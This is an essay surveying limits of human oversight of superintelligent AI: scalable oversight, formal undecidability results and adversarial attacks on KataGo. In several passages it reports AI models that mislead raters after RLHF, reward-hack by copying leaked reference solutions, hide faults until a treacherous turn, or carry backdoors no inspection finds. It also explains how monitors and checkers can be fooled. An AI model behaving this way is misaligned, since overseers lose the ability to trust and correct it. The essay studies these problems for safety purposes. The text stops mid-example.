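# Whether Human Oversight Can Catch Misalignment in a Superintelligent System

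## What it means to oversee a system more capable than its overseers

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system produces or does, and correct or stop it when something is wrong. This works as long as they can tell good work from bad. A superintelligent system is one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so people would be unable to judge much of its work. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods to keep supervision reliable when the system is more capable than its supervisors.

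*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a real OpenAI product of about that size, written entirely by the company's coding agent, Codex. Three engineers, later seven, set the tasks, and roughly 1,500 batches of changes went into the product over five months. The engineers could review a batch but did not have to, and other agents did most of the reviewing.

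That product is ordinary software. A good engineer could probably understand any page of it, but time ran short. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect that the volume of AI output will usually overwhelm human checkers long before the output is too hard for experts. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". With a superintelligent system, checkers would face difficulty as well as volume. The question is whether people who judge such a system mainly by what it says and does could catch its faults, including those that neither the system nor its designers can see.

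### Overseers and what they can see

Misalignment, the fault that worries researchers most, is a system's tendency to pursue something other than what its designers or users intend. An overseer is anyone or anything that evaluates the system's outputs or conduct. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) include smaller AI models and groups of imperfect evaluators as well as humans. The capability gap is how much more capable the system is than its overseer.

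White-box inspection means examining a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes as it runs). Black-box inspection means examining only the system's outputs and actions. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the leading labs' monitoring may well be a mixture of the two. White-box access alone does not settle much, because nobody can yet work out a model's behaviour from its weights the way a programmer can read code.

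An overseer much less capable than the system it oversees cannot check the system's work by redoing it and comparing the results. Oversight must therefore stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states.

### Who knows about the fault

Hidden faults differ in who knows about them, and a method that exposes one sort may do nothing for another.

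A system may know of a fault and conceal it. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) discusses the extreme version, the "treacherous turn", in which a power-seeking system behaves helpfully because it knows it is in training, then causes catastrophic harm once it knows it is no longer in training.

In a milder case, the system has never revealed the fault but could do so if asked in the right way. Burns and colleagues base much of their hope on this case. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the overseer only has to elicit that knowledge. Cotra's example was GPT-3, which had learned from a great deal of medical writing but answered health questions like a random internet user.

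Overseers are in the worst position when the system does not know about the fault either. Irving mentions experiments in which human debaters produced false arguments whose flaw neither side could find. Making a system honest does not help here. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, which is reporting what is true, so a system with a mistaken belief can be honest and still mislead its overseers.

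*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a probing method, which looks for signs of deception in a model's activations. The method detects deliberately planted sabotage in a code-writing model almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance. But it did no better than chance on models that had picked up misleading habits through ordinary training. This does not prove that those models were unaware of misleading anyone, but it does mean that a method's success against planted faults is weak evidence that it will catch faults that arise on their own.

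### Contradictions and wrong goals

A hidden inconsistency is a contradiction among a system's beliefs, goals or behaviours that neither the system nor its designers have noticed. Irving recalls an example from around 2022, when DeepMind had a question-answering model, Sparrow, that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it on some poetry, it still avoided such statements when answering factual questions, but it would readily write horrible racist poems. The contradiction appeared only when a request combined the two skills.

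A system with a coherent but wrong goal could give answers that all agree with one another while working towards something nobody asked for. It would then pass the natural test for contradictions, which is to ask the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stay the same. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, mention this test as a first thing to try, but add that it is "not guaranteed to succeed across the board". Wen and colleagues saw something like this problem on a small scale, in models that learned to defend wrong answers with consistent but untrue arguments.

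An overseer can also make the opposite mistake, searching for a hidden aim and finding none in a system whose faults do not come from a single aim. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, argues that current models are like this. In its account, which it calls speculative, the models try to appear successful, and most of this behavior comes from "a kludge of motivations" that did well in training rather than from a single wrong goal.

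### How a grader's mistakes get into the system

Overseers also shape the systems they judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then train the first model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. With AI feedback, another model replaces the human raters. Burns and colleagues call the human version very effective when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. When evaluators cannot, their ratings measure how good the work looks, and training still pushes the model towards high ratings.

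Wen and colleagues measured the effect by training small language models on reading questions and programming problems, then having 45 people judge the answers. The evaluators had 3 minutes for a question about a long text and 10 minutes for a program. Across three set-ups, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. In one set-up, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. On the programming task, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. The models were weak by today's standards and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures will not apply to other settings. But the same effect can occur whenever a trained system can find the mistakes its grader makes.

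Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting errors in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes an early example in which a boat sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing a virtual race. In a newer case, the models in *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, copied reference solutions they found in the version history and leftover build files of the software they were working on. In one early run, they did this in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of coding tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, so training reinforced the copying. The team removed the leaks it had identified. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against combining all such behaviour into one rate, since fooling a reward model and tampering with a test environment are different mechanisms.

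Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the average reward rises while the share of correct answers falls. Let p be the share of answers that an automatic grader accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is p, and the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the reward rises by 0.10 but the share of correct answers falls from 0.45 to 0.36. In general, the share of correct answers falls whenever p · dq/dt is greater than (1 − q) · dp/dt, meaning that the rise in the error rate among accepted answers removes more correct answers than the rise in acceptance adds.

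They also prove that a monitor cannot tell from the grader's verdicts alone whether the grader has accepted wrong answers. The training record looks the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, so a monitor that sees only this record raises the alarm equally often in both cases. The proof assumes that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond those verdicts. A person who understands the work does have some, which is why reading the code helps and why it matters if people can no longer do so.

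### Testing overseers on questions with known answers

To test whether overseers can do their job, experimenters must know the correct answers, or ground truth, and withhold them from the overseers. Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, called "sandwiching". The experimenters choose a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, and ask the ordinary people to get expert-quality work from the model. They may question or train the model but may not consult the experts, who only judge the result at the end. For instance, laypeople might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without help from a doctor or a textbook.

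Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could only chat with the model, so they could not inspect its internals, and the researchers used answer keys in place of experts. One task used specialist exam questions. The other asked about stories of some 5,000 words and allowed five minutes, too little time to read them. Participants with the model's help scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The study was small, with 100 questions and four participants counted per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who outperformed the model unaided, because that person was not less capable than the system they were overseeing.

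Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and no such experts exist for a superintelligent system. Cotra anticipated this problem and guessed that methods that work for people at several levels of ability, across several subjects, have a good chance of still working once a model surpasses the best humans. Irving expects a sharp change around that point and notes that none of the labs' evidence comes from beyond it.

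A related design, weak-to-strong supervision, replaces the people with a weaker AI model whose labels train a stronger one. Researchers score it by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak supervisor's score, "strong ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and "weak-to-strong" is the strong model's score after training on the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model reaches 80% with correct labels and 72% with the supervisor's. The PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

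Nobody can compute the ceiling without ground truth, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that there will be none for tasks humans cannot evaluate. The PGR is also calculated from averages. In the example, 28% of the answers are still wrong, and readers cannot tell from the PGR of 0.6 whether those are the ones that matter.

### What counts as catching a fault

An overseer's detection rate is the share of real faults it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases it flags. Both matter, since an overseer could detect every fault by flagging every case. Human overseers may also carry out a good check wrongly, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) counts this source of error separately. If a check lets 5% of false claims through, and people carry it out wrongly 10% of the time, up to 15% of false claims can get through.

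How rare the fault is matters as much as how good the overseer is. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions with AI agents by the research organisation Transluce, which found severe cheating, such as lying about success or weakening review, in nearly 2% of them. If 200 of 10,000 sessions involved severe cheating, an overseer who flagged 90% of those sessions and 5% of the others would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 490.

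| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cheating | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No severe cheating | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are real, about 27%. If just one session in 10,000 were bad, the same overseer would probably catch it, but would also raise about 500 false alarms. Someone then has to investigate every alarm closely enough to tell whether it is real, which requires an ability to judge the work that a large capability gap takes away.

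If a share f of the items is faulty, overseers who check n items at random will hit at least one faulty item with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues propose to audit whether researchers understand the AI-written work they approve. They calculate that a 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. If one item in 10,000 is faulty, the same formula gives about 46,000. All these figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure they check. An auditor who recognises nine in ten would need about 100 audits instead of 90.

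Overseers also have to detect problems early enough to act on them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in AI-written research code can pass into the models that developers train with that code. Removing it then requires retraining, and by that stage the flaw may no longer be detectable. In a treacherous turn of the kind Cotra discusses, an overseer who watches only from outside might see nothing wrong until the harm had begun.

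## What logic says about a system checking its own consistency

If people cannot check a superintelligent system's work, one idea is to have the system check itself and report any contradictions it finds. Mathematicians have studied a precise version of this idea. David Hilbert wanted a proof that arithmetic is free of contradictions, and in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that the usual theories of arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency. Several papers now apply Gödel's theorem and related results to AI, and some conclude that nobody can ever verify that an advanced system is safe, which is more than the theorems prove.

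### Gödel's second theorem

A formal theory is a set of axioms plus rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is the usual example. A theory is consistent if its rules never yield both a statement and its negation. If a consistent theory can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

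The theorem has conditions. A computer program must be able to list F's axioms. F needs enough arithmetic to encode statements and proofs as numbers, so that "F is consistent" becomes a claim about numbers, namely that none of them encodes a proof of 0 = 1. And F's way of expressing "F proves A", written □A, has to behave properly:

1. If F proves A, then F proves □A.
2. F proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
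3. F proves □A → □□A.

Gödel constructed a sentence G that is equivalent, within F, to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, then by the first condition it would also prove □G, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G. As Detlefsen explains in *Gödel’s theorems* (1998), the second theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside F, which gives a proof in F of "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G and so, by the first argument, be inconsistent.

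So a theory that meets the conditions and proves its own consistency must be inconsistent. An inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency because, in classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, notes a less formal problem in ordinary software, where a program that verifies itself may contain an error that makes it wrongly certify its own correctness.

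The theorem does not prevent anyone from finding a contradiction that exists. A computer that lists an inconsistent theory's proofs one by one will eventually reach a contradiction, although nobody can say in advance how long that will take. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege about a contradiction in the axioms from which Frege had spent years deriving arithmetic. Frege had missed it, but recognised the problem once Russell pointed it out. Russell was an outsider to the work, but he was Frege's equal and could read every axiom.

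### A consistency proof from a different theory

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used a different theory to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. He assigned each proof in Peano arithmetic an ordinal, a kind of number that extends counting beyond the whole numbers. He then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this step would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so Peano arithmetic contains no proof of a contradiction.

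The ordinals in Gentzen's proof all lie below one called ε₀. Peano arithmetic cannot prove the principle he needed, induction up to ε₀, but the rest of his proof requires only a much weaker arithmetic. His theory and Peano arithmetic each prove things the other cannot, so neither is stronger overall. A checker therefore doesn't have to be more powerful than a system in every respect to establish something the system cannot establish about itself.

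However, anyone who doubted Peano arithmetic now has to trust induction up to ε₀, and Gentzen's theory cannot prove its own consistency either. The trust required is fairly limited, because the theorem that Peano arithmetic is consistent is true as long as Gentzen's theory is itself consistent. If Peano arithmetic did contain a contradiction, the faulty proof could be checked line by line within Gentzen's theory, and the result would contradict that theorem.

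Yampolskiy describes the same regress for verifiers in general, and it also affects chains of AI overseers. Each verifier needs another to check it, so confidence can grow but never reaches 100%. The last verifier is typically a single human whom nobody can verify. Unlike overseers of AI, Gentzen knew exactly what he was checking, because the axioms and rules of Peano arithmetic fit on a page.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

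A related theorem concerns a system that has to trust another system like itself. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if F proves □P → P ("if F proves P, then P is true"), then F proves P. So a consistent theory can prove □P → P only for statements P that it already proves. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where P is 0 = 1, because "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that F is consistent.

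*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to an AI that builds or becomes a new version of itself. Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving in F that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same F. The AI cannot predict everything a more capable successor will do. It knows only that the successor will have proved each action safe in F. To conclude that those actions are safe, it needs the principle "if F proves that this action is safe, then it is safe", and by Löb's theorem F can prove this only for actions that it already proves safe. In this simple setup, the AI cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve one that uses a weaker theory that F can prove sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

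In the post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky explained that proof might matter because a system may modify itself many times, and small independent risks add up. If each of 1,000 modifications carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. The paper presents partial ways around the obstacle, but Yudkowsky described its content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

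Limits on memory and time do not remove the difficulty, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded resources. Reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs might remove it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch some first results for agents that reason this way. In the simplest result, an agent chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation, and it never strictly prefers to modify itself as long as its success depends only on how it behaves. They call this result unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once has no later self to trust. Their next result treats decisions separately but assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable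 assumption".

Even a complete theorem of this sort would be a limited safety check. It would show that a system has no reason to change itself, but that could also be true of a system with a wrong goal.

### From the halting problem to "alignment cannot be verified"

Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to outside checkers as well. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so the theorem does not cover features of the program's text, such as its length.

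The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish running on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs and inputs. If we had a perfect checker for harmful programs, we could use it to solve the halting problem. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if that run ends, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T halts on I, so checking it for harm would tell us whether T halts. Since no algorithm can do this in every case, no perfect checker can exist. The general proof follows the same pattern with other properties in place of harm.

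*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; final journal version 2021), makes this argument about AI. Even in the best case, where people can state a perfectly reliable set of control strategies, a control program must still work out whether the system will do harm before deciding whether to let it run. The paper assumes that a superintelligent system can run any program and takes in data as complex as the state of the world, and concludes from this that strict containment is impossible in principle.

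Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a more direct way to defeat a verifier. A model could contain a copy of the verifier, run it on the model's own code, and do the opposite of what the verdict predicts. If the verdict is "aligned", the model gives a misaligned output.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) extends the argument. It defines an AGI as a system that can compute anything computable and can modify itself without limit, and applies Rice's theorem to the system's behaviour over unlimited inputs. For finite machines, it uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no procedure can certify safety across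 all possible finite hardware configurations.

The paper then applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Let Φ be a procedure that takes a program and returns its modified successor. Whether Φ leaves a program's safety status unchanged is a property of what the program does. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and some technical conditions hold, the theorem applies, so no algorithm can determine for every program whether its safety will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever".

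Another of the paper's theorems is closer to what overseers do. If a checker examines a finite set of inputs at each stage, someone can construct a system that behaves well on all of those inputs and badly on others, and the checker will approve it every time. The proof works because the constructor knows in advance which inputs the checker will use. An overseer who chooses inputs at random and keeps them secret could find a bad one, though the chance is small if bad inputs are rare.

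### All programs and one program

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey many theorems of this sort. They conclude that those about deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security, and they warn that some of the theorems are too specific or have hidden assumptions that limit their use. Rice's theorem shows that no method works for every program, and the usual mistake is to conclude that no method works for a particular one. Programmers regularly prove, for example, that a particular sorting program sorts every list correctly.

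Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which now also show that one case can be solved even when no algorithm solves them all. A busy beaver is the simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts, and no algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 programs with five internal states were unresolved. People believed these programs ran forever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, confirming that the record-holder from 1989 was the winner. That success does not make larger cases easy. A six-state program found in 2010 writes over 10^18267 symbols.

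Rice's theorem also rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. It allows a checker that answers "safe" when it has a proof and "unknown" otherwise. Overseers could refuse to run any program marked "unknown", but they would then reject many safe programs along with the unsafe ones. Alfonseca and colleagues respond that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as software for train scheduling, and that a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that their theorem does not establish.

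The conclusion about self-modification has the same weakness. Suppose a program answers addition questions from a table and returns "unknown" for any question not in it. Each modification adds one correct entry. The program keeps changing forever, yet a short proof shows that it will never give a wrong sum. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply if designers permit only changes that cannot break safety, and also discusses requiring an AI to provide a proof of safety before it acts. According to the paper, these measures reduce the AI's capacity for self-improvement or prevent safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Those drawbacks might be large, but they do not show that checking is impossible.

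### Systems built to be checkable

Because of Rice's theorem, Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from components with proven properties, joined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system after training. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt within a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network always halts because it does a fixed amount of computation for each output. That guarantee can disappear when someone runs the network in a loop as an agent, but capping the number of iterations would restore it.

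If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, a checker can in principle try all 2^L inputs. This makes alignment decidable but impractical to check, because even 38 characters of text at 8 bits each (304 bits) allow more than 10^91 possible inputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a method that needs less computation, in which a judge function examines each output as the system runs and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default.

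A filter like this makes the system aligned by construction, but only to the extent that the judge function recognises bad outputs. Someone still has to write that function, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. If people cannot tell whether a million lines of code are safe, they cannot easily write a function to check. The title of the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), is more confident than the 2024 text, which states that decidability is not a solution to the alignment problem.

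Gumbau Mezquita replies that an exhaustive search that halts can settle whether one fixed finite system is safe, but does not certify every finite configuration the system might later become. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats one check as permanent, but a weaker one to someone who checks a particular network before using it and again after each change. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also concerns a single method for all statements about finite structures. A proof of one particular statement may still cover every finite size at once, as a proof that a sorting program is correct does.

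The paper's more practical argument is about computing time. Checking even one finite system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory and unlimited time. Gumbau Mezquita claims that the worst cases have no sub-exponential checking procedure if P ≠ PSPACE, the widely believed but unproved assumption that some of these problems take more than polynomial time. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. Ruling out those that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential would take a stronger assumption.

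A well-known assumption of the stronger kind was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Claims that a check is too slow lost their support if they relied on the hypothesis, although the checks may still be slow. The undecidability results still stand because the theorems of Gödel, Löb, Turing, Rice and Trakhtenbrot never depended on it.

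In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a model can plant certain faults in it that no efficient inspection will find. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

### Why a trained model is not a formal theory

Applying Gödel's theorem to an AI system requires treating the system as a formal theory. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) models an agent's reasoning as a consistent theory that can represent arithmetic and whose statements a program can list. It argues, partly from the second incompleteness theorem, that such an agent cannot in general verify how far ahead its own predictions remain accurate.

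A trained language model does not fit that description. It has no list of axioms, and it may give different answers to the same question. If it writes a proof in Peano arithmetic, the limits of Peano arithmetic apply to that proof. But the model is not tied to one theory, so if asked whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can switch to Gentzen's methods. Gödel's theorem therefore does not rule out a model finding its own contradictions, but gives no reason to expect it either.

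A single contradiction in a classical theory makes every statement provable, but a model with contradictory dispositions does not start asserting everything. Sparrow, the DeepMind model that wrote racist poems, still avoided racist statements in its factual answers. A contradiction in a model is therefore less destructive, but it may be harder to notice. An overseer could question the model for a long time and see nothing wrong, because the fault appears only in the situations that trigger it. Outsiders have found faults of this kind in superhuman game-playing programs.

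## Flaws in superhuman programs that outsiders found

The clearest example is KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Enthusiasts and professionals have used it since 2019 to practise and analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program that beat KataGo in almost every game, although human amateurs can beat the second program.

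In ordinary play, KataGo is still stronger than the best human players. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone head start and a time advantage in an official match against it in 2026, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

### A mistake about rings

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones never move, but a connected group comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. So players have to judge which groups are safe, partly by counting the empty points next to each one.

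KataGo often misjudges the safety of a large group of stones that forms a ring. Its creator, David Wu, gave a likely explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, where he posted as lightvector. Roughly speaking, the neural network seems to start at some point in a group and move along it in every direction, counting empty points until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network counts the same points repeatedly and rates the ring as very safe when it may be about to be captured. Wu estimated that this faulty method works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one.

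KataGo estimates its chance of winning at every turn, but these estimates gave no useful warning that it was losing. Wang and colleagues found that the estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of a game that KataGo went on to lose, and often collapsed only one move before the opponent captured the ring. Looking further ahead helped in many positions but not all. In five positions from lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions.

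Wu had known for a few years that programs of this type often misjudge rings, but nobody knew that an opponent could produce such a ring in game after game and win with it. Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only when their program found it.

### Training an opponent to find the flaw

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues used a similar method, but their program (the adversary) played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When the adversary looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required more access than an ordinary opponent has, since the researchers could run the network on any position, but the adversary never used the network's weights directly.

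An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full program and learned little. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weaker versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it began to win. Later they also let KataGo search further before each move.

The first adversary instead got KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. When they repeated the training, the new adversary discovered the rings.

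The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary used about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The search for a flaw took more than a million games, according to Mezha.Media's summary of a newspaper report.

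Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, then learned to use the attack without a computer by studying the adversary's games. The Financial Times reported that Pelrine ranked one level below the top amateur level. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, a version of KataGo that the researchers did not run. Pelrine won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

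Strong players had used the program for years without finding the flaw. A machine had to find it before people could understand and exploit it.

White-box inspection also became more informative once the attack existed. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a ring with its activations on the same position after changing one stone to break the ring. The activations differed strongly in a few places in one layer. That comparison might help locate the fault, but the researchers could make it only because they already knew that rings were the problem.

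### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023 this training had worked against the original adversary, which won none of 400 games against a new version of KataGo that searched well ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it began to win again, still by capturing rings.

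In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two repairs of their own. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each program.

| Program | Repair | Adversary's win rate | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice games with rings | 47% | 4,096 |
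| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice games with rings | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus positions from newer attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo, retrained by Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| New program by Tseng and colleagues | A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

In the nine-round repair, the researchers trained an adversary, trained KataGo to beat it, trained the adversary to win again, and so on. The final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary then learned to beat this final version, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. The defence had some effect, because this adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. But the last adversary from the nine rounds, which had more training, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched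 65,536 positions per move.

One possible cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas and so might have trouble recognising a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program that used a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. That program also lost to opponents that played for rings. The researchers now suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself, because such a program seldom meets opponents that play this way.

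The researchers also found an unrelated flaw in KataGo. One adversary set up situations in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

Some of the results are encouraging. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and in the nine-round experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. Their tests end with the version of May 2024, and a match in ordinary play, like Shin's, is weak evidence of whether later versions still misjudge rings. Each repair looked successful until someone searched for new attacks, which is worrying for overseers.

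### Contradictions as evidence of error

In Go, the final score shows who was right, but many questions that people would put to a superintelligent system have no comparable check. For these, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes looking for contradictions. The overseer picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if the overseer doesn't know those answers. If a model's answers break the relation, at least one of them is wrong.

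A team cannot win the football World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the groups. Someone who knows nothing about football can check this. The check doesn't show which of two conflicting answers is wrong, and answers that pass it can still be wrong.

Fluri and colleagues first tried the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating the board in a position without pawns or castling doesn't affect either side's chances, so the rating should stay the same. The rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions.

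A player with only one legal move has no choice to make, so the rating should also be the same before and after that move. It shifted by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of 400,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, the program's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the move it recommended.

These failures are rare, and they become rarer as the program gets stronger. Letting it search eight times as many positions cut their number by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so random testing would need more samples to find any in a better system. An automatic search that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradiction larger found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

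They also tested legal judgments, where experts often disagree. They described 1,560 real suspects to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, and asked whether to grant each one bail. Then they altered the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail based on the original record but granted it based on a worse one.

A second legal model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its verdict. But when the researchers used the model's internal attention values to find the fact given the most weight, rewording that fact reversed half of the "no violation" verdicts. Here the overseers used information from inside the model to choose which outside test to run.

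### A bettor who cannot lose

Probabilities allow an exact version of these checks. Suppose a forecaster gives three probabilities for Saturday:

- It will rain: 60%.
- If it rains, the match will be cancelled: 50%.
- It will rain and the match will be cancelled: 40%.

The third number should be the product of the first two, 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, so the forecaster has contradicted itself. If it will take bets at its own odds, a bettor can profit from the contradiction with three bets:

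1. Pay $30 for a ticket that pays $50 if it rains.
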